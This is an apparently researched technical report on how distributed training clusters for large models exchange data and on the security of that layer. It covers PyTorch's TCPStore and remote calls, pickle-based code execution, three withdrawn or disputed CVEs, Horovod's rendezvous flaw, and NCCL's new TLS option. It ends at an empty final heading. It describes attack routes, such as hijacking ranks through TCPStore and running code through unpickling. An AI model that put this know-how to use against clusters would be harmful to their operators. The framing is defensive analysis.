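# Distributed training infrastructure for large models and the security of its communication layers

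## How the machines in a training run exchange data

Distributed training uses many computers at once to train one machine-learning model, and today's large language models are all trained this way. Each machine in the cluster (a node) usually holds several GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. One process (a worker) usually drives each GPU. The workers divide the computation and exchange results over a network after every training step, and often within a step.

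Most of the software that carries these exchanges is designed for a trusted network, so it neither checks who sent a message nor encrypts what it sends. Its developers chose this design knowingly, for speed, and it may be reasonable for a cluster in a locked room with a single user. Whether it is reasonable elsewhere depends on what the machines send one another, when in the run they send it, and what the receiving program does with it.

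### Why one GPU is not enough

A model is a large collection of numbers called weights. One training step runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass) and measures the error. It then works backwards from the error (the backward pass) to compute a gradient, which lists how each weight should change. A routine called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

Training a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by present standards, takes more memory than the 80 GB on an NVIDIA H100, the GPU used in many recent runs. At two bytes per number, the weights and the gradient take 16 GB each. Common optimizers also keep a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages for it, typically 12 bytes per weight in all, which adds 96 GB. The total is 128 GB, not counting the intermediate results stored during the forward pass. Newer GPUs have more memory, but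 time is the harder limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 57 years.

Training clusters can contain tens of thousands of GPUs. In *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report running their software on as many as 24,000 GPUs. In *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics*, a draft for the body that writes internet standards, Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) describe a network layout for more than 32,000 GPUs.

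### Dividing the work

Engineers can split a model across GPUs in several ways, and the data that crosses the network differs a good deal between them. The definitions here follow *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics*, a companion draft by Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026).

In data parallelism, every worker holds the whole model and processes a different slice of the training data. After each backward pass, the workers exchange gradients and add them together, so that each worker ends up with the same total. This step is an all-reduce, the best-known collective operation. A collective operation is a communication step in which every worker in a group takes part. The volume of data exchanged depends on the number of weights, not on how much training data each worker has just processed.

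Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across workers. Each worker computes part of a layer's result, and the group has to combine the parts before the next layer can start. The workers therefore exchange activations, the intermediate values of the computation, within every layer. This communication is so demanding that engineers mostly keep tensor parallelism inside a single node, where the links between GPUs are faster than the network.

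Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to each worker or node, which forms one stage of the pipeline. In the forward pass, a stage processes a small batch and sends its activations to the next stage; in the backward pass, it sends gradients to the previous one. Only neighbouring stages exchange data, so no collective operation is necessary.

Sharded parallelism, best known as ZeRO, is a form of data parallelism in which the workers divide up the model's training state, which each would otherwise store in full. Stage 1 divides the optimizer state, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. In stage 3, each worker must collect a layer's weights from its peers just before using them, so the workers send weights at every step as well as the gradients that plain data parallelism sends.

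Models built from many "expert" sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, add one more communication pattern. Workers send each token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts, so every worker may have different data to send to every other worker. N workers can create up to N(N−1) separate flows, or 9,120 for a group of 96.

Large runs combine several of these methods, and the combination affects what an eavesdropper can learn. Gradients and activations carry only indirect information about the training data, but a tap on a third-stage sharded run exposes the weights themselves unless someone has added encryption.

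### From launch to the first weight update

A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes starts a run by finding free nodes and launching a copy of the training script for each worker. It also gives each worker its number in the run (its rank), the total number of workers, and the network address of the node running rank 0. These small messages about what to run and which node to contact are control traffic, as distinct from the bulk traffic of gradients, weights and activations.

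In PyTorch, the open-source framework in which developers write most large training programs, the next stage is rendezvous, in which the processes find each other and exchange the details they need to communicate. Each process receives its rank, the number of processes, and access to a shared key-value store, according to PyTorch's reference manual for these functions, *Distributed communication package*. The usual store is TCPStore, a small network service on the rank 0 node. Workers write their addresses into it and read those of the others, and no worker proceeds until all have joined. This control traffic is small, perhaps a few kilobytes, but the rest of the run depends on it. Anyone able to write false entries into the store could send workers to the wrong address.

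Then the workers form groups. A run that combines data and tensor parallelism needs separate groups for each, and on NVIDIA hardware the NCCL library usually handles the traffic within them. One worker generates an identifier for the group and sends it to the other members, who use it to join. According to NVIDIA, the identifier can be sent over any communication channel between the CPUs; PyTorch uses the store. The identifier's stated purpose is to let processes determine that they belong to the same group, which is different from proving that they are authorized to join it.

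Once the groups are in place, the workers can process the first batch. In a plain data-parallel run, the forward pass sends nothing over the network. The backward pass produces a gradient on every GPU, and the all-reduce that combines these gradients is the first heavy bulk traffic of the run. Each worker then performs its own optimizer step. Every worker repeats the same computation, but as the PyTorch developers point out, this avoids sending out the new weights, because workers that apply the same gradients to the same weights get the same result.

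If one worker contributes a false gradient, the all-reduce mixes it into the total and every copy of the model goes wrong in the same way, so comparing the copies afterwards does not reveal the error. The software does little to catch even honest mistakes. For example, one PyTorch function that combines several lists of numbers at once does not check that the workers' lists have matching shapes, and if they don't, it returns wrong results without an error. According to the manual, the check is omitted for speed.

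Workers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer data, to storage so that a long run can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are also bulk traffic, but they generally travel over the management and storage network, which is separate from the one between the GPUs. In one cluster that Zhang and colleagues followed over ten months of 2025, failed network links were the most common fault, ahead of failed GPUs. A single failed link can stall a collective operation until it times out and ends the whole run. The operators then restart from the last checkpoint, which requires a new rendezvous and new groups, so the delicate control exchanges at the start of a run happen many times over its life.

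Some control traffic travels over the same fast network as bulk traffic, so an operator who protects only the management network does not protect all of it. For example, PyTorch lets workers send each other arbitrary Python objects, such as settings or lists of file names. When NCCL carries these objects between nodes, PyTorch first converts them into arrays of numbers on the GPU, and they cross the fast network in the same form as bulk traffic. NCCL also sends small control messages of its own over that network. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a receiver tells the sender which memory address to write to and provides the key that permits the write.

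### What an all-reduce costs

The simplest way to add up gradients would be to send them all to one worker. With eight workers holding 16 GB of gradients each, that worker would receive 112 GB and send 112 GB back, while the other seven workers' network links sat mostly idle.

The ring algorithm spreads the load evenly. Arrange N workers in a circle and let each cut its gradient, of size G, into N equal chunks. In the first round every worker sends one chunk to its right-hand neighbour, which adds it to its own copy of the same chunk. In the next round each worker passes on the chunk it has just added to. After N−1 rounds every worker holds one chunk that contains the contributions of all. This half of the procedure is a reduce-scatter. The finished chunks then travel round the circle for another N−1 rounds, without any adding, until everyone has all of them (an all-gather). Each worker has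 sent 2(N−1) chunks of size G/N, so

data sent per worker = 2 × (N−1)/N × G

Hu and colleagues count 2N−1 steps in NCCL's version, which agrees with this, because in the final step the workers only receive.

For the 8-billion-weight model, G is 16 GB. On 8 GPUs, each worker sends 14 chunks of 2 GB, or 28 GB. If each GPU reaches the others through a network card rated at 400 gigabits a second, which moves at most 50 GB a second, the exchange takes at least 0.56 seconds. Eight GPUs inside one node would use their faster internal links instead. Adding workers only slightly increases the amount each one sends, so that with 1,024 workers each sends 1.998 times G, or just under 32 GB. This is why the method scales as far as it does, although more workers also need more rounds, which adds to the time lost to delays between rounds.

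In a ring all-gather, each link carries (N−1)/N of the data. Someone tapping one link of a simple eight-worker ring in a third-stage sharded run would therefore see seven eighths of the weights each time the group gathered them. Real systems run several rings at once over several cards, so one cable carries less than that.

The effect of the 0.56 seconds on training speed depends on how much of it overlaps with computation. If each step needs 0.5 seconds of computation and communication starts only afterward, the step lasts 1.06 seconds and the GPUs spend more than half of it waiting. Most frameworks reduce this wait by sending the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working on earlier ones. Calabria and colleagues measure the benefit as an overlap fraction, which is one minus the ratio of visible communication time (the part that lengthens the step) to total communication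 time. If overlap shortened the step to 0.7 seconds, only 0.2 of the 0.56 seconds would remain visible, a fraction of about 0.64. Anything that slows the network, including encryption, lengthens every step once the added communication time can no longer overlap with computation. Developers who leave security out "for performance reasons" are trying to avoid this delay.

### Messages that can run code

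A gradient arrives as plain numbers. The receiving machine has their count and type in advance and writes them into reserved memory. A hostile sender can supply bad numbers, which may ruin the model, but unless the receiving code has a bug, the sender cannot make the machine do anything except arithmetic on them.

To send a Python object, a program has to turn it into bytes, and the standard way of doing that in Python is a format called pickle. A pickle consists of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. These instructions can store a number, build a list, look up a function by name, or call that function with given arguments. The last two are needed because Python can rebuild some kinds of object only by calling a function. The bytes name the function, so whoever wrote them chooses which one Python calls. Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so any hostile code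 runs before the receiving program has an object to inspect.

The PyTorch developers attach a warning to the functions that send and receive objects, calling pickle "known to be insecure" and telling users to apply them only to data they trust. An attack works only if the attacker's bytes reach the program and the program unpickles them. A program can prevent this either by switching to a format that holds only data or by verifying where the bytes came from before it reads them.

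The same problem affects checkpoints, which PyTorch has traditionally stored as pickles. The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6 recommends the safetensors format, which is the safest option but supports the fewest kinds of content. It also describes a restricted pickle reader, which accepts only a short list of object types, as secure to the developers' knowledge. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) has since recorded a flaw through which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code despite the restriction. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

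### Who can connect, and what protects a message

Whether an attacker can send data to a program depends first on which network interfaces the program listens on. A node typically has several: an internal one that reaches only the machine itself, one on the management network, one or more on the network between the GPUs, and sometimes one with a public internet address. A service can listen on one interface or on all of them. Listening on all is convenient because the same configuration works on any machine, but a service intended only for the GPU network will then also accept connections on any public address the node has, unless a firewall blocks them. For this reason, vLLM's developers advise users of their widely used engine for running trained models to set a specific address instead of relying on the default.

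Choosing one interface reduces the number of people who can connect, but a service needs authentication to establish who they are. Encryption hides the content of messages from anyone who intercepts them, and an integrity check reveals whether a message has changed on the way. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, can provide all three if both ends prove their identity, but a connection can have any one of them without the others. An encrypted service open to everyone will still carry out an attacker's instructions. A password at the start of a connection is little help if someone can slip forged packets in later. An ordinary checksum detects errors caused by a damaged cable, but an attacker who alters a message can compute a new checksum to match. Preventing that takes a check based on a secret key, which the packet checks in RDMA, the protocol that carries most gradients, do not use.

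PyTorch's distributed functions include neither authentication nor encryption. The PyTorch developers state in their policy that these functions are for internal communication only, that they accept connections from anywhere, and that anybody with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the program. This warning does not distinguish between parts that behave differently. It is literally true of PyTorch's remote procedure calls, which exist to let one process run functions on another. TCPStore stores values and the collective operations combine numbers, so whether someone can use them to run code depends on what the program does with the bytes, above all on whether it unpickles them.

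### Four attackers

A program's trust boundary is the line inside which it accepts messages without checking who sent them. For most training software, this boundary is the edge of the network, so the risk depends on whether an attacker starts inside or outside the network.

An outside attacker on the internet starts with only an address and can do harm only if a service in the cluster listens on a public interface or there is another way in. A correctly configured firewall stops most such attempts, so successful ones usually result from a configuration mistake, sometimes one that a poorly chosen default made easy.

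Another tenant on the same network is either a customer of the same cloud or a colleague with a job on the same cluster. Shared networks are common enough that Calabria and colleagues include a test of how much two or more training jobs slow each other down when they compete for the same links. The security risk depends on whether one tenant's machines can send packets to another's. If the operator has not separated them, a malicious tenant is already inside the trust boundary and can open connections like any worker. Eavesdropping is harder, because a switch normally delivers a packet only to its destination.

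A compromised worker is a process in the run that an attacker controls, perhaps through a malicious software package. It has a valid rank, belongs to the right groups, and holds the keys if the cluster uses encryption, so it passes authentication. Defenses therefore have to limit what a member can do, by never unpickling data from peers and by checking for gradients that seem wrong.

The owner of the hardware is the cloud company, the data-centre operator, or anyone else with comparable physical control. An owner can read a machine's memory as well as its cables, so encrypting network traffic does not keep data from the owner if the keys sit unprotected in that memory. The main technical defence is a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read the code and data inside. Most customers instead trust the owner because they have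 a contract, which is hard to do when the hardware belongs to strangers who have volunteered it over the internet.

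## PyTorch remote calls and the vulnerability reports that were withdrawn

PyTorch's remote procedure call framework, torch.distributed.rpc, lets one worker run a function on another. In 2024, security researchers filed three reports saying that it does this without any checks. Huntr, the bug-bounty platform that issued CVE numbers for two of them, later withdrew both. The third is still published but marked as disputed. PyTorch's developers argue that the framework is working as intended, so the disagreement is over whether documented behavior can count as a vulnerability.

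### How a remote call works

A process joins by giving the framework a unique name, such as "Trainer3" or "ParameterServer2", along with its rank and the number of workers in the run. After rendezvous, it can send and receive calls. It does not have to declare in advance which functions other workers may call.

The caller then specifies a destination worker, a function and the arguments. *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019, last revised May 2026), PyTorch's reference manual for these calls, gives an example in which worker 0 asks worker 1 to add 3 to a pair of ones. If the function is ordinary Python, the caller packs it and its arguments into an object called a PythonUDF ("user-defined function"), pickles the object and sends the bytes. Pickle normally records a function's name and location but not its code, so the receiver needs its own copy of the function. The receiver unpickles the bytes,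 calls the function with the arguments and returns the result, which in the example is a pair of fours.

The caller can wait for the answer, or continue working and collect it later. It can also leave the result on the other machine and keep only a reference to it, which avoids moving large objects. A function running on one worker can make further calls. In another of the manual's examples, worker 0 calls worker 1, which gets worker 2 to do part of the sum before replying. This is convenient for programmers, but it also lets an attacker who controls one worker reach the others through it.

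The sender influences what the receiver runs at two points. When the receiver unpickles the data, hostile bytes can make it run code. It then calls whichever function the sender has named. The withdrawn reports concern different points, and a fix for one would not have fixed the other.

### What programmers use it for

Remote calls suit programs in which the workers have different jobs. The classic example is a parameter server, a process that stores weights for others to fetch and update. In the manual's example, a driver process creates a large table of learned vectors on the server and passes a reference to a trainer, without needing the table itself. The framework can also run the backward pass across all the machines used in the forward pass, then an optimizer on each machine that holds some of the weights. Developers have also used it for reinforcement learning and for federated learning,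 in which participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server.

A large pretraining run has little need for any of this, because its workers mostly do the same thing at the same time, and collective operations are designed for that. Remote calls are also poorly suited to heavy GPU traffic. According to PyTorch, a program has to copy numbers from the GPU to ordinary memory before it can pass them as arguments, and GPU support is still in beta, with several features that users should avoid. For the 8-billion-weight model discussed earlier, passing gradients this way would mean copying 16 GB out of every GPU at every step.

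The framework is also in maintenance mode, so new features are unlikely. It might have kept a role in language-model training through pipeline parallelism, but PyTorch's tutorial *Distributed Pipeline Parallelism Using RPC* (2024) is now deprecated and redirects readers to a newer one. On PyTorch's user forum, the topic list in *About the distributed-rpc category* has only four threads with activity in 2025, the latest in June. These signs are not a count of users, and some companies may depend on remote calls in private code. Still, the programs at risk are probably older or unusual ones, and they do not include typical language-model pretraining runs.

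### Three reports about one behaviour

Huntr received the first report on 12 April 2024, and the researcher earned a $1,500 bounty, according to Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. Huntr published the report on 6 June as CVE-2024-5480. Its original wording is preserved in the change history of *CVE-2024-5480* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It describes a flaw in the remote call. A worker can name a built-in Python function such as eval, which runs text as code, and the "master node" (in effect, the one running rank 0) will run it without checking.

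The report had a severity score of 10, the maximum. Such scores come from a fixed set of questions about how an attack works and how much damage it does. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* preserves the answers for this one, which assume an easy attack over the network by someone with no privileges. That does not fit the description very well, because the attacker it describes is a worker that already belongs to the training run.

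Sources also disagreed about which versions had the flaw. Huntr's text blamed versions before 2.2.2, which implied that 2.2.2 had fixed it. Heise's *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node* reported that CERT-Bund, the German government's warning service, put the limit at versions below 2.2.3. It found no mention of a fix in the release notes for 2.2.2 or 2.3. Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, filed the problem as "grave" for the Linux distribution Debian on 11 June. He could not find a fix in the code of 2.2.2 either, and advised, "do not trust CVE descriptions". On 1 October he closed the bug as a non-issue, citing the objections of PyTorch's developers and their security policy, and said he hoped the CVE would be rejected. Huntr rejected it the next day.

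By then Huntr had reserved a number for a second report, which it published as CVE-2024-7804 on 20 March 2025, more than five months after rejecting the first. The complaint was now that PyTorch up to version 2.3.1 unpickled a PythonUDF, turning its bytes back into an object, without verifying it first. The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) shows an initial score of 9.8 and a rejection on 1 April, twelve days after publication. According to a copy kept by GitLab, GitHub withdrew its own advisory on the grounds that the report described known functionality.

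Within an hour of the rejection, the score in OpenCVE's history fell from 9.8 to 2.6. The new score is for a flaw that lets an attacker alter a little data but read none. That cannot describe the reported behaviour, because someone who can run code in a process can read whatever the process can read. A score of 2.6 was therefore far too low if the report was valid, and an invalid report needed no score.

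The third report, CVE-2024-48063, concerns RemoteModule, a wrapper that lets a program place part of a model on another worker and call it remotely. Here too the complaint is that unpickling can run a sender's code. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE system, assigned the number. Its *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) has remained public since 29 October 2024, with a note that several parties dispute the report because the behaviour is intended. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* classes the problem as unimportant and says the report should probably be rejected like the first one. Debian's developers have contacted MITRE about it. As of August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) still listed the report as disputed.

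The three reports give 2.2.2, 2.3.1 and 2.4.1 as the last (or nearly the last) affected version. Each was more likely a recent release when somebody tested the software than the last version before a fix, because a real fix after the first report should have kept 2.3.1 and 2.4.1 out of the later reports. The behaviour seems to have stayed the same throughout.

### What PyTorch's policy excludes

Both sides of the dispute cite the passage in PyTorch's security policy that gives performance as the reason for leaving out authentication and encryption. In the text accompanying version 2.6, PyTorch's developers state that the passage covers remote calls, TCPStore and the library beneath the collective operations, all of which "execute the workload sent without performing any checks".

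Earlier in the same document, the developers state that they do not count any of the topics in the section on using PyTorch securely as vulnerabilities. The distributed features are one of those topics, so a researcher who reports that remote calls lack authentication is repeating something the developers have already published and ruled out as a bug.

PyTorch's manual has covered remote calls since 2019, but the security warning came later. *Reporting Security Issues*, the seven-line policy that accompanied version 1.13.1, does not mention distributed features. The warning was in place by the time of *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, an undated later change that added a section on how the project builds its releases. It is unclear whether the developers wrote the warning before or after the April 2024 report. If they wrote it afterwards, it would look more like a reply to the researchers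 than a notice to users, although the manual had explained for years that remote calls run functions on other machines.

### Running a peer's code and running a stranger's

The developers' case is strongest against CVE-2024-5480 as Huntr worded it. One of the manual's examples calls Python's built-in min function on another worker. Calling eval is the same operation with a different function, so the alleged flaw is hard to distinguish from the intended feature. Blocking eval would not have helped much, because many other Python functions can start programs or load code.

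*Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024), by the security company Protect AI, made a more serious proposal, an allow-list that would restrict workers to functions known to be safe. Many systems for remote calls work this way, and checking a name against a list takes almost no time. But every training program would have to declare its functions beforehand. An allow-list would also fail to prevent the attack in CVE-2024-7804 if the worker unpickled each message before checking the list, because the hostile code would already have run. To block both kinds of attack, the developers would also have to stop using pickle for these messages, and programmers could no longer send any Python object they liked. The framework might well be better with these limits, but programmers would have to use it very differently.

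One user usually launches all the workers from the same script with the same privileges, so a hostile worker that takes over the rank 0 node already had much of the access it gains. It may gain more if that node holds passwords or data that the others lack, and an intruder who controlled one machine may now control all of them. These losses are real, but a severity score of 10 out of 10 is too high for most runs.

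The defence is much weaker when the caller is not one of the workers. The manual describes running functions for other workers, not for anyone who can reach the port. PyTorch could require each worker to prove its identity without breaking legitimate calls. The reports largely overlooked this and focused on PyTorch's failure to restrict the function or verify the pickle, although its failure to check who is calling is a stronger objection.

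Performance doesn't explain the omission very well either. Encryption slows the whole run, but workers can check identities once, when they open a connection, which might take milliseconds in a run of several weeks. This check would not catch packets forged later, but it would stop most attackers, including an outsider who finds an open port and another tenant who connects to it.

Authentication would not help against a compromised worker, which has valid credentials. People who do not trust one another should not use this framework together, even with authentication. This is a problem for federated learning, where the participants are often separate organizations.

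The researchers argue more broadly that people will deploy an unsafe default unsafely, whatever the policy says. The manual gives them some support, since its two opening warnings are about maintenance mode and GPU support, not security. A programmer who learned remote calls from its examples could easily never open the separate policy file. However, there is no sign in the public records that anyone has attacked these calls in practice. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed CVE-2024-48063 in January 2025, it noted a proof of concept but no active exploitation, and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack. The lack of known attacks may only mean that few exposed programs use the framework. Ray is better evidence for the researchers, because its developers took a similar position and its users were attacked.

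Huntr was probably right to withdraw its two reports, given what they alleged. But the missing authentication is still a weakness, and the developers did not make exposed workers any safer by documenting it.

### Where other projects draw the line

Like PyTorch, other machine-learning projects exclude some dangers from their definitions of a vulnerability. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, begin their security guidance by explaining that models are programs that TensorFlow executes. PyTorch's policy has almost the same sentence. Both projects expect users to treat a model from an untrusted source as cautiously as any other untrusted program, and they leave much of the responsibility for malicious checkpoint files to the user. In January 2026 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, approved a change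 by ngxson (2026), in *security*, that narrowed their definition of a vulnerability.

Such rules make sense because bounties reward researchers for filing reports, and without a stated scope the maintainers would have to argue every case from scratch. But the people who write the rules would also have to make the repairs, so they have an interest in keeping the scope narrow. If documentation alone were enough to rule out a report, a project could dismiss any flaw by describing it.

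A fairer test might be whether a user could have guessed the behaviour from the feature's purpose. Anyone who uses a remote call knows that it runs code on another machine, so PyTorch passes for calls from peers, but it does less well for calls from strangers. TCPStore listens on every network interface by default, which matters in the vLLM case. That default would fail the test, because users wouldn't expect it from a feature that stores keys and values.

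On 20 March 2025, Huntr published vulnerability reports about PyTorch (CVE-2024-7804) and Horovod (CVE-2024-10190), a library for data-parallel training. Both concern programs that unpickle bytes from the network, and both started with a score of 9.8. Huntr withdrew the PyTorch report twelve days later, but the Horovod report is still in force. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in ElasticRendezvousHandler in horovod/horovod* (2025) has the status "published", and OSV's *Horovod Vulnerable to Command Injection* (2026) added the flaw to a database of flaws in Python packages in June 2026.

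The flaw is in the service that Horovod's workers use to find each other when they can join or leave during a run. Like PyTorch's rendezvous, the service contains a key-value store. A client saves a value by sending it as encoded text in a web request, which the service decodes and unpickles. An attacker can therefore run code on the server by sending a malicious value, without needing a password. The flaw affects versions up to and including 0.28.1. Neither OSV's description nor the one in *CVE-2024-10190* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a fixed version or mentions a dispute.

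Horovod's store fails the test of purpose, since nobody expects saving a value to run a program. The developers could also replace the pickle with a plain data format without breaking the store, as long as the values are simple settings. On this reading, Huntr had a good reason to treat the two reports differently. But Huntr may simply have responded to objections. PyTorch has active maintainers with a written policy, and they objected, while perhaps nobody did so on Horovod's behalf. In that case, the different treatment is weak evidence about the merits of the reports.

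### What happens after a rejection

Most companies learn of a CVE through a scanner, which compares the names and versions of their installed packages with a database of known flaws. This works well when one version has a bug and the next one fixes it, but poorly for PyTorch's remote calls, where the danger depends on whether a program uses them and who can reach its port. A program that never starts the remote call framework does not accept remote calls, whichever version of PyTorch it has.

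In the PyTorch forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a developer reported that the scanner Black Duck had flagged CVE-2024-5480 as a high risk in a project that only used pre-trained models. The developer upgraded from PyTorch 2.2.2 to 2.4.1, but the warning remained. A PyTorch maintainer linked to the security policy and pointed out that the CVE had since been rejected. However, Black Duck had its own entry for the problem, with a separate number. The developer eventually attached a note citing the discussion, and the team in charge of the scanner removed the flag by hand.

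Other copies of the report also stayed up after it was rejected. The scanner vendor Checkmarx still gives the score as 10 out of 10 in *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')*. Red Hat's main entry, *CVE-2024-5480* (Benatto, 2024), had the status "new" in November 2025 and named 2.2.2 as the version with the fix, although Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, had closed its own copy, *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* (Benatto, 2024), as "not a bug" in October 2024. The South Korean security company AhnLab told customers in *PyTorch's torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory* that 2.2.3 and 2.3.1 contained a patch. Anyone who upgraded on that advice was no safer from remote calls than before.

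Rejecting a CVE does not correct these copies, and NVD leaves rejected CVEs out of its search results by default. Anyone who finds the official entry learns only that the numbering authority rejected or withdrew the CVE, not why, although the page still includes a full Spanish translation of the original claim. The behaviour in this case is real, but a reader cannot tell from the page whether the researcher made a mistake, somebody filed the same flaw twice, or the developers intend the behaviour.

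Vulnerability databases disagree about which versions the disputed report affects. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) scores CVE-2024-48063 at 9.8 and gives 2.5.0 as the fixed version. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-48063* (2024), a copy of the NVD entry, marks only versions up to 2.4.1 as vulnerable. Debian lists its 2.6.0 packages as vulnerable, with no fix. Debian is probably right, since the developers still warn in the policy accompanying 2.6 that remote calls run whatever arrives. The other databases' maintainers may have taken "up to 2.4.1" in the report to mean that the next release was safe. A company that relies on those databases would see a critical alert and clear it by upgrading to 2.5.0, but its worker processes would still accept calls from anyone who could connect.

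Rejecting the reports is an improvement for the many users who never use remote calls, because it ends a false alarm. The few who run them on an open network lose an alert that was badly worded but might have made them check their setup. No upgrade will help them, so they have to control who can reach the machines. vLLM's developers repeat PyTorch's warnings to their own users and recommend a dedicated, isolated network for the nodes, with firewalls that open only the necessary ports. Administrators have to check a cluster's open ports and firewall rules to see whether it meets that standard, because a list of package versions doesn't show them.

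## NCCL and the NVIDIA training frameworks built on it

On NVIDIA hardware, large pretraining runs exchange gradients through NCCL. Unlike PyTorch's remote calls, NCCL does not let one machine name a function for another to run, so an attacker who reaches it can do less than one who reaches a remote-call port. But NCCL carries the most valuable traffic in the cluster, and until recently it could not verify who was sending that traffic.

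### Joining a group

NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator* explains that each worker joins a group by giving NCCL its rank and the group's shared identifier, which the training program must send to the workers beforehand. In NCCL's source code, the identifier consists mainly of a network address and a random 64-bit number. The members connect to that address over ordinary TCP, report their own addresses and learn those of their neighbours. They then exchange descriptions of their GPUs and network cards, and each member uses these to work out the same plan of who sends to whom.

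The 64-bit number is the closest thing to a check on the sender. AMD's *Environment Variables*, part of the manual for its version of NCCL, calls it a "magic" value, which the two ends compare when they open a connection. Each group has its own value for start-up. Other connections, including those that prepare RDMA transfers, use a fixed default unless the operator sets another value. AMD suggests using the scheduler's job number and says the purpose is to reduce accidental cross-talk between jobs that share machines.

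The default value is the same in every job, so it cannot distinguish one NCCL job from another. Checking a job number can catch a process that has connected to the wrong job, but job numbers are rarely secret on a shared cluster, so an attacker could supply the right one. The group's random number is much harder to guess, but it is only as secret as the channel that carried it. PyTorch puts the identifier in TCPStore, which responds to any client that can connect. Someone who read it there could probably claim a rank before the real worker did, because nothing in the exchange ties a rank to a particular process.

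Who can attempt this depends on which network interface NCCL uses. NCCL picks one automatically and opens TCP ports on it. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting*, it may try interfaces that cannot reach the other nodes. By default it avoids the machine's internal interface and those belonging to Docker, a system for isolating programs, and it prefers interfaces whose names suggest InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters. None of these rules excludes a public interface. The operator can restrict the interfaces and the range of ports NCCL uses, and probably should on any node with a public address.

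### The new encryption option

By default, NCCL does not encrypt network traffic, and NVIDIA's *Setup* leaves it to users to provide a secure network. The page now also describes an encryption option, which requires NCCL to be built with the OpenSSL 3 encryption library and the training program to give every process the same secret key, at least 32 bytes long, before any networking starts. Each connection then opens with a TLS 1.3 handshake, in which both ends prove that they hold the key, and gets its own fresh encryption keys. If OpenSSL is missing or the key is invalid, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. This is the right choice, because a silent fallback would leave operators believing their traffic was encrypted.

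The option appears to be very new. Neither NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for versions 2.27.5 to 2.30.3 nor its *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lists it. NVIDIA now distributes version 2.32.7, so the option probably arrived with 2.32. Many clusters are likely to be running an older version.

It also covers only TCP connections that belong to NCCL, which leaves out most of the routes that gradients take.

| Route | How the data moves | Covered by NCCL's TLS |
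|---|---|---|
| Start-up and coordination | TCP connections between processes | Yes |
| NVLink | One GPU accesses another's memory directly, usually inside a node | No |
| Shared memory | One process writes to the node's main memory and another reads it | No |
| Built-in socket transport | Through main memory at both ends, with TCP in between | Yes |
| RDMA | Network cards move data between nodes with little help from the processors | No |
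| External network plugin | Whatever the plugin's supplier has built | No, if it uses its own transport |

The lack of protection for RDMA is more serious than the gaps for NVLink and shared memory, where an eavesdropper would usually need access to the node itself. Hu and colleagues describe how NCCL falls back on sockets for bulk traffic when the network card does not support RDMA. A cluster fast enough for a large run will normally have RDMA, so TLS protects the run's start-up but leaves its gradients readable. NCCL's small control messages on that network are also RDMA writes, so TLS does not protect them either.

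Protecting start-up still helps, since an outsider without the key can no longer join the group. But the key shows only that a process belongs to the job, not which rank it should have. NVIDIA's *Types* lists the shared key as the only mode, with no option for per-worker credentials, so a compromised worker could impersonate any other. NVIDIA also leaves it to the application to distribute the key, and a program that sent it through TCPStore would expose it to the outsiders it is meant to exclude.

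### Rings, trees and arriving data

By default, NCCL chooses between ring and tree algorithms based on how the GPUs are connected and the size of the message. A ring uses the network's capacity well, but data must pass through every worker in turn. Hu and colleagues report a delay of about 6 microseconds per hop for the protocol that NCCL uses for large messages. With 1,024 workers, the 2,046 rounds of a ring all-reduce would add roughly 12 milliseconds of delay, even for a small gradient.

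In a tree, each worker adds its children's numbers to its own and passes the result up, and the total then comes back down. A balanced tree of 1,024 workers has about ten levels, so a message needs around 20 hops, or 0.12 milliseconds. But about half the workers are at the bottom, where they relay nothing and their links are underused. NCCL avoids this by running two trees at once, arranged so that almost every worker at the bottom of one is higher up in the other.

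For short messages, NCCL can also use a low-latency protocol that sends every four bytes of data with a four-byte flag marking them as ready. The receiver reads the data as soon as it detects the flag, which cuts the delay to about 1 microsecond per hop but sacrifices at least half the bandwidth. A variant called LL128 sends 120 bytes of data with an eight-byte flag. It takes about 2 microseconds per hop and uses about 95% of the bandwidth.

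The flag shows that the data has arrived, but not who wrote it or whether the numbers are right. For example, LL128 works only on hardware that never splits a 128-byte write. NCCL disables it on other hardware, and NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* warns that forcing it on can corrupt data. If NCCL checked the numbers themselves, that mistake should produce an error. NCCL can check on each call that the program has supplied valid GPU memory addresses, which would catch programming mistakes but not a false gradient. This check has been off by default since version 2.2.12 because it adds delay.

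### A thin vulnerability record

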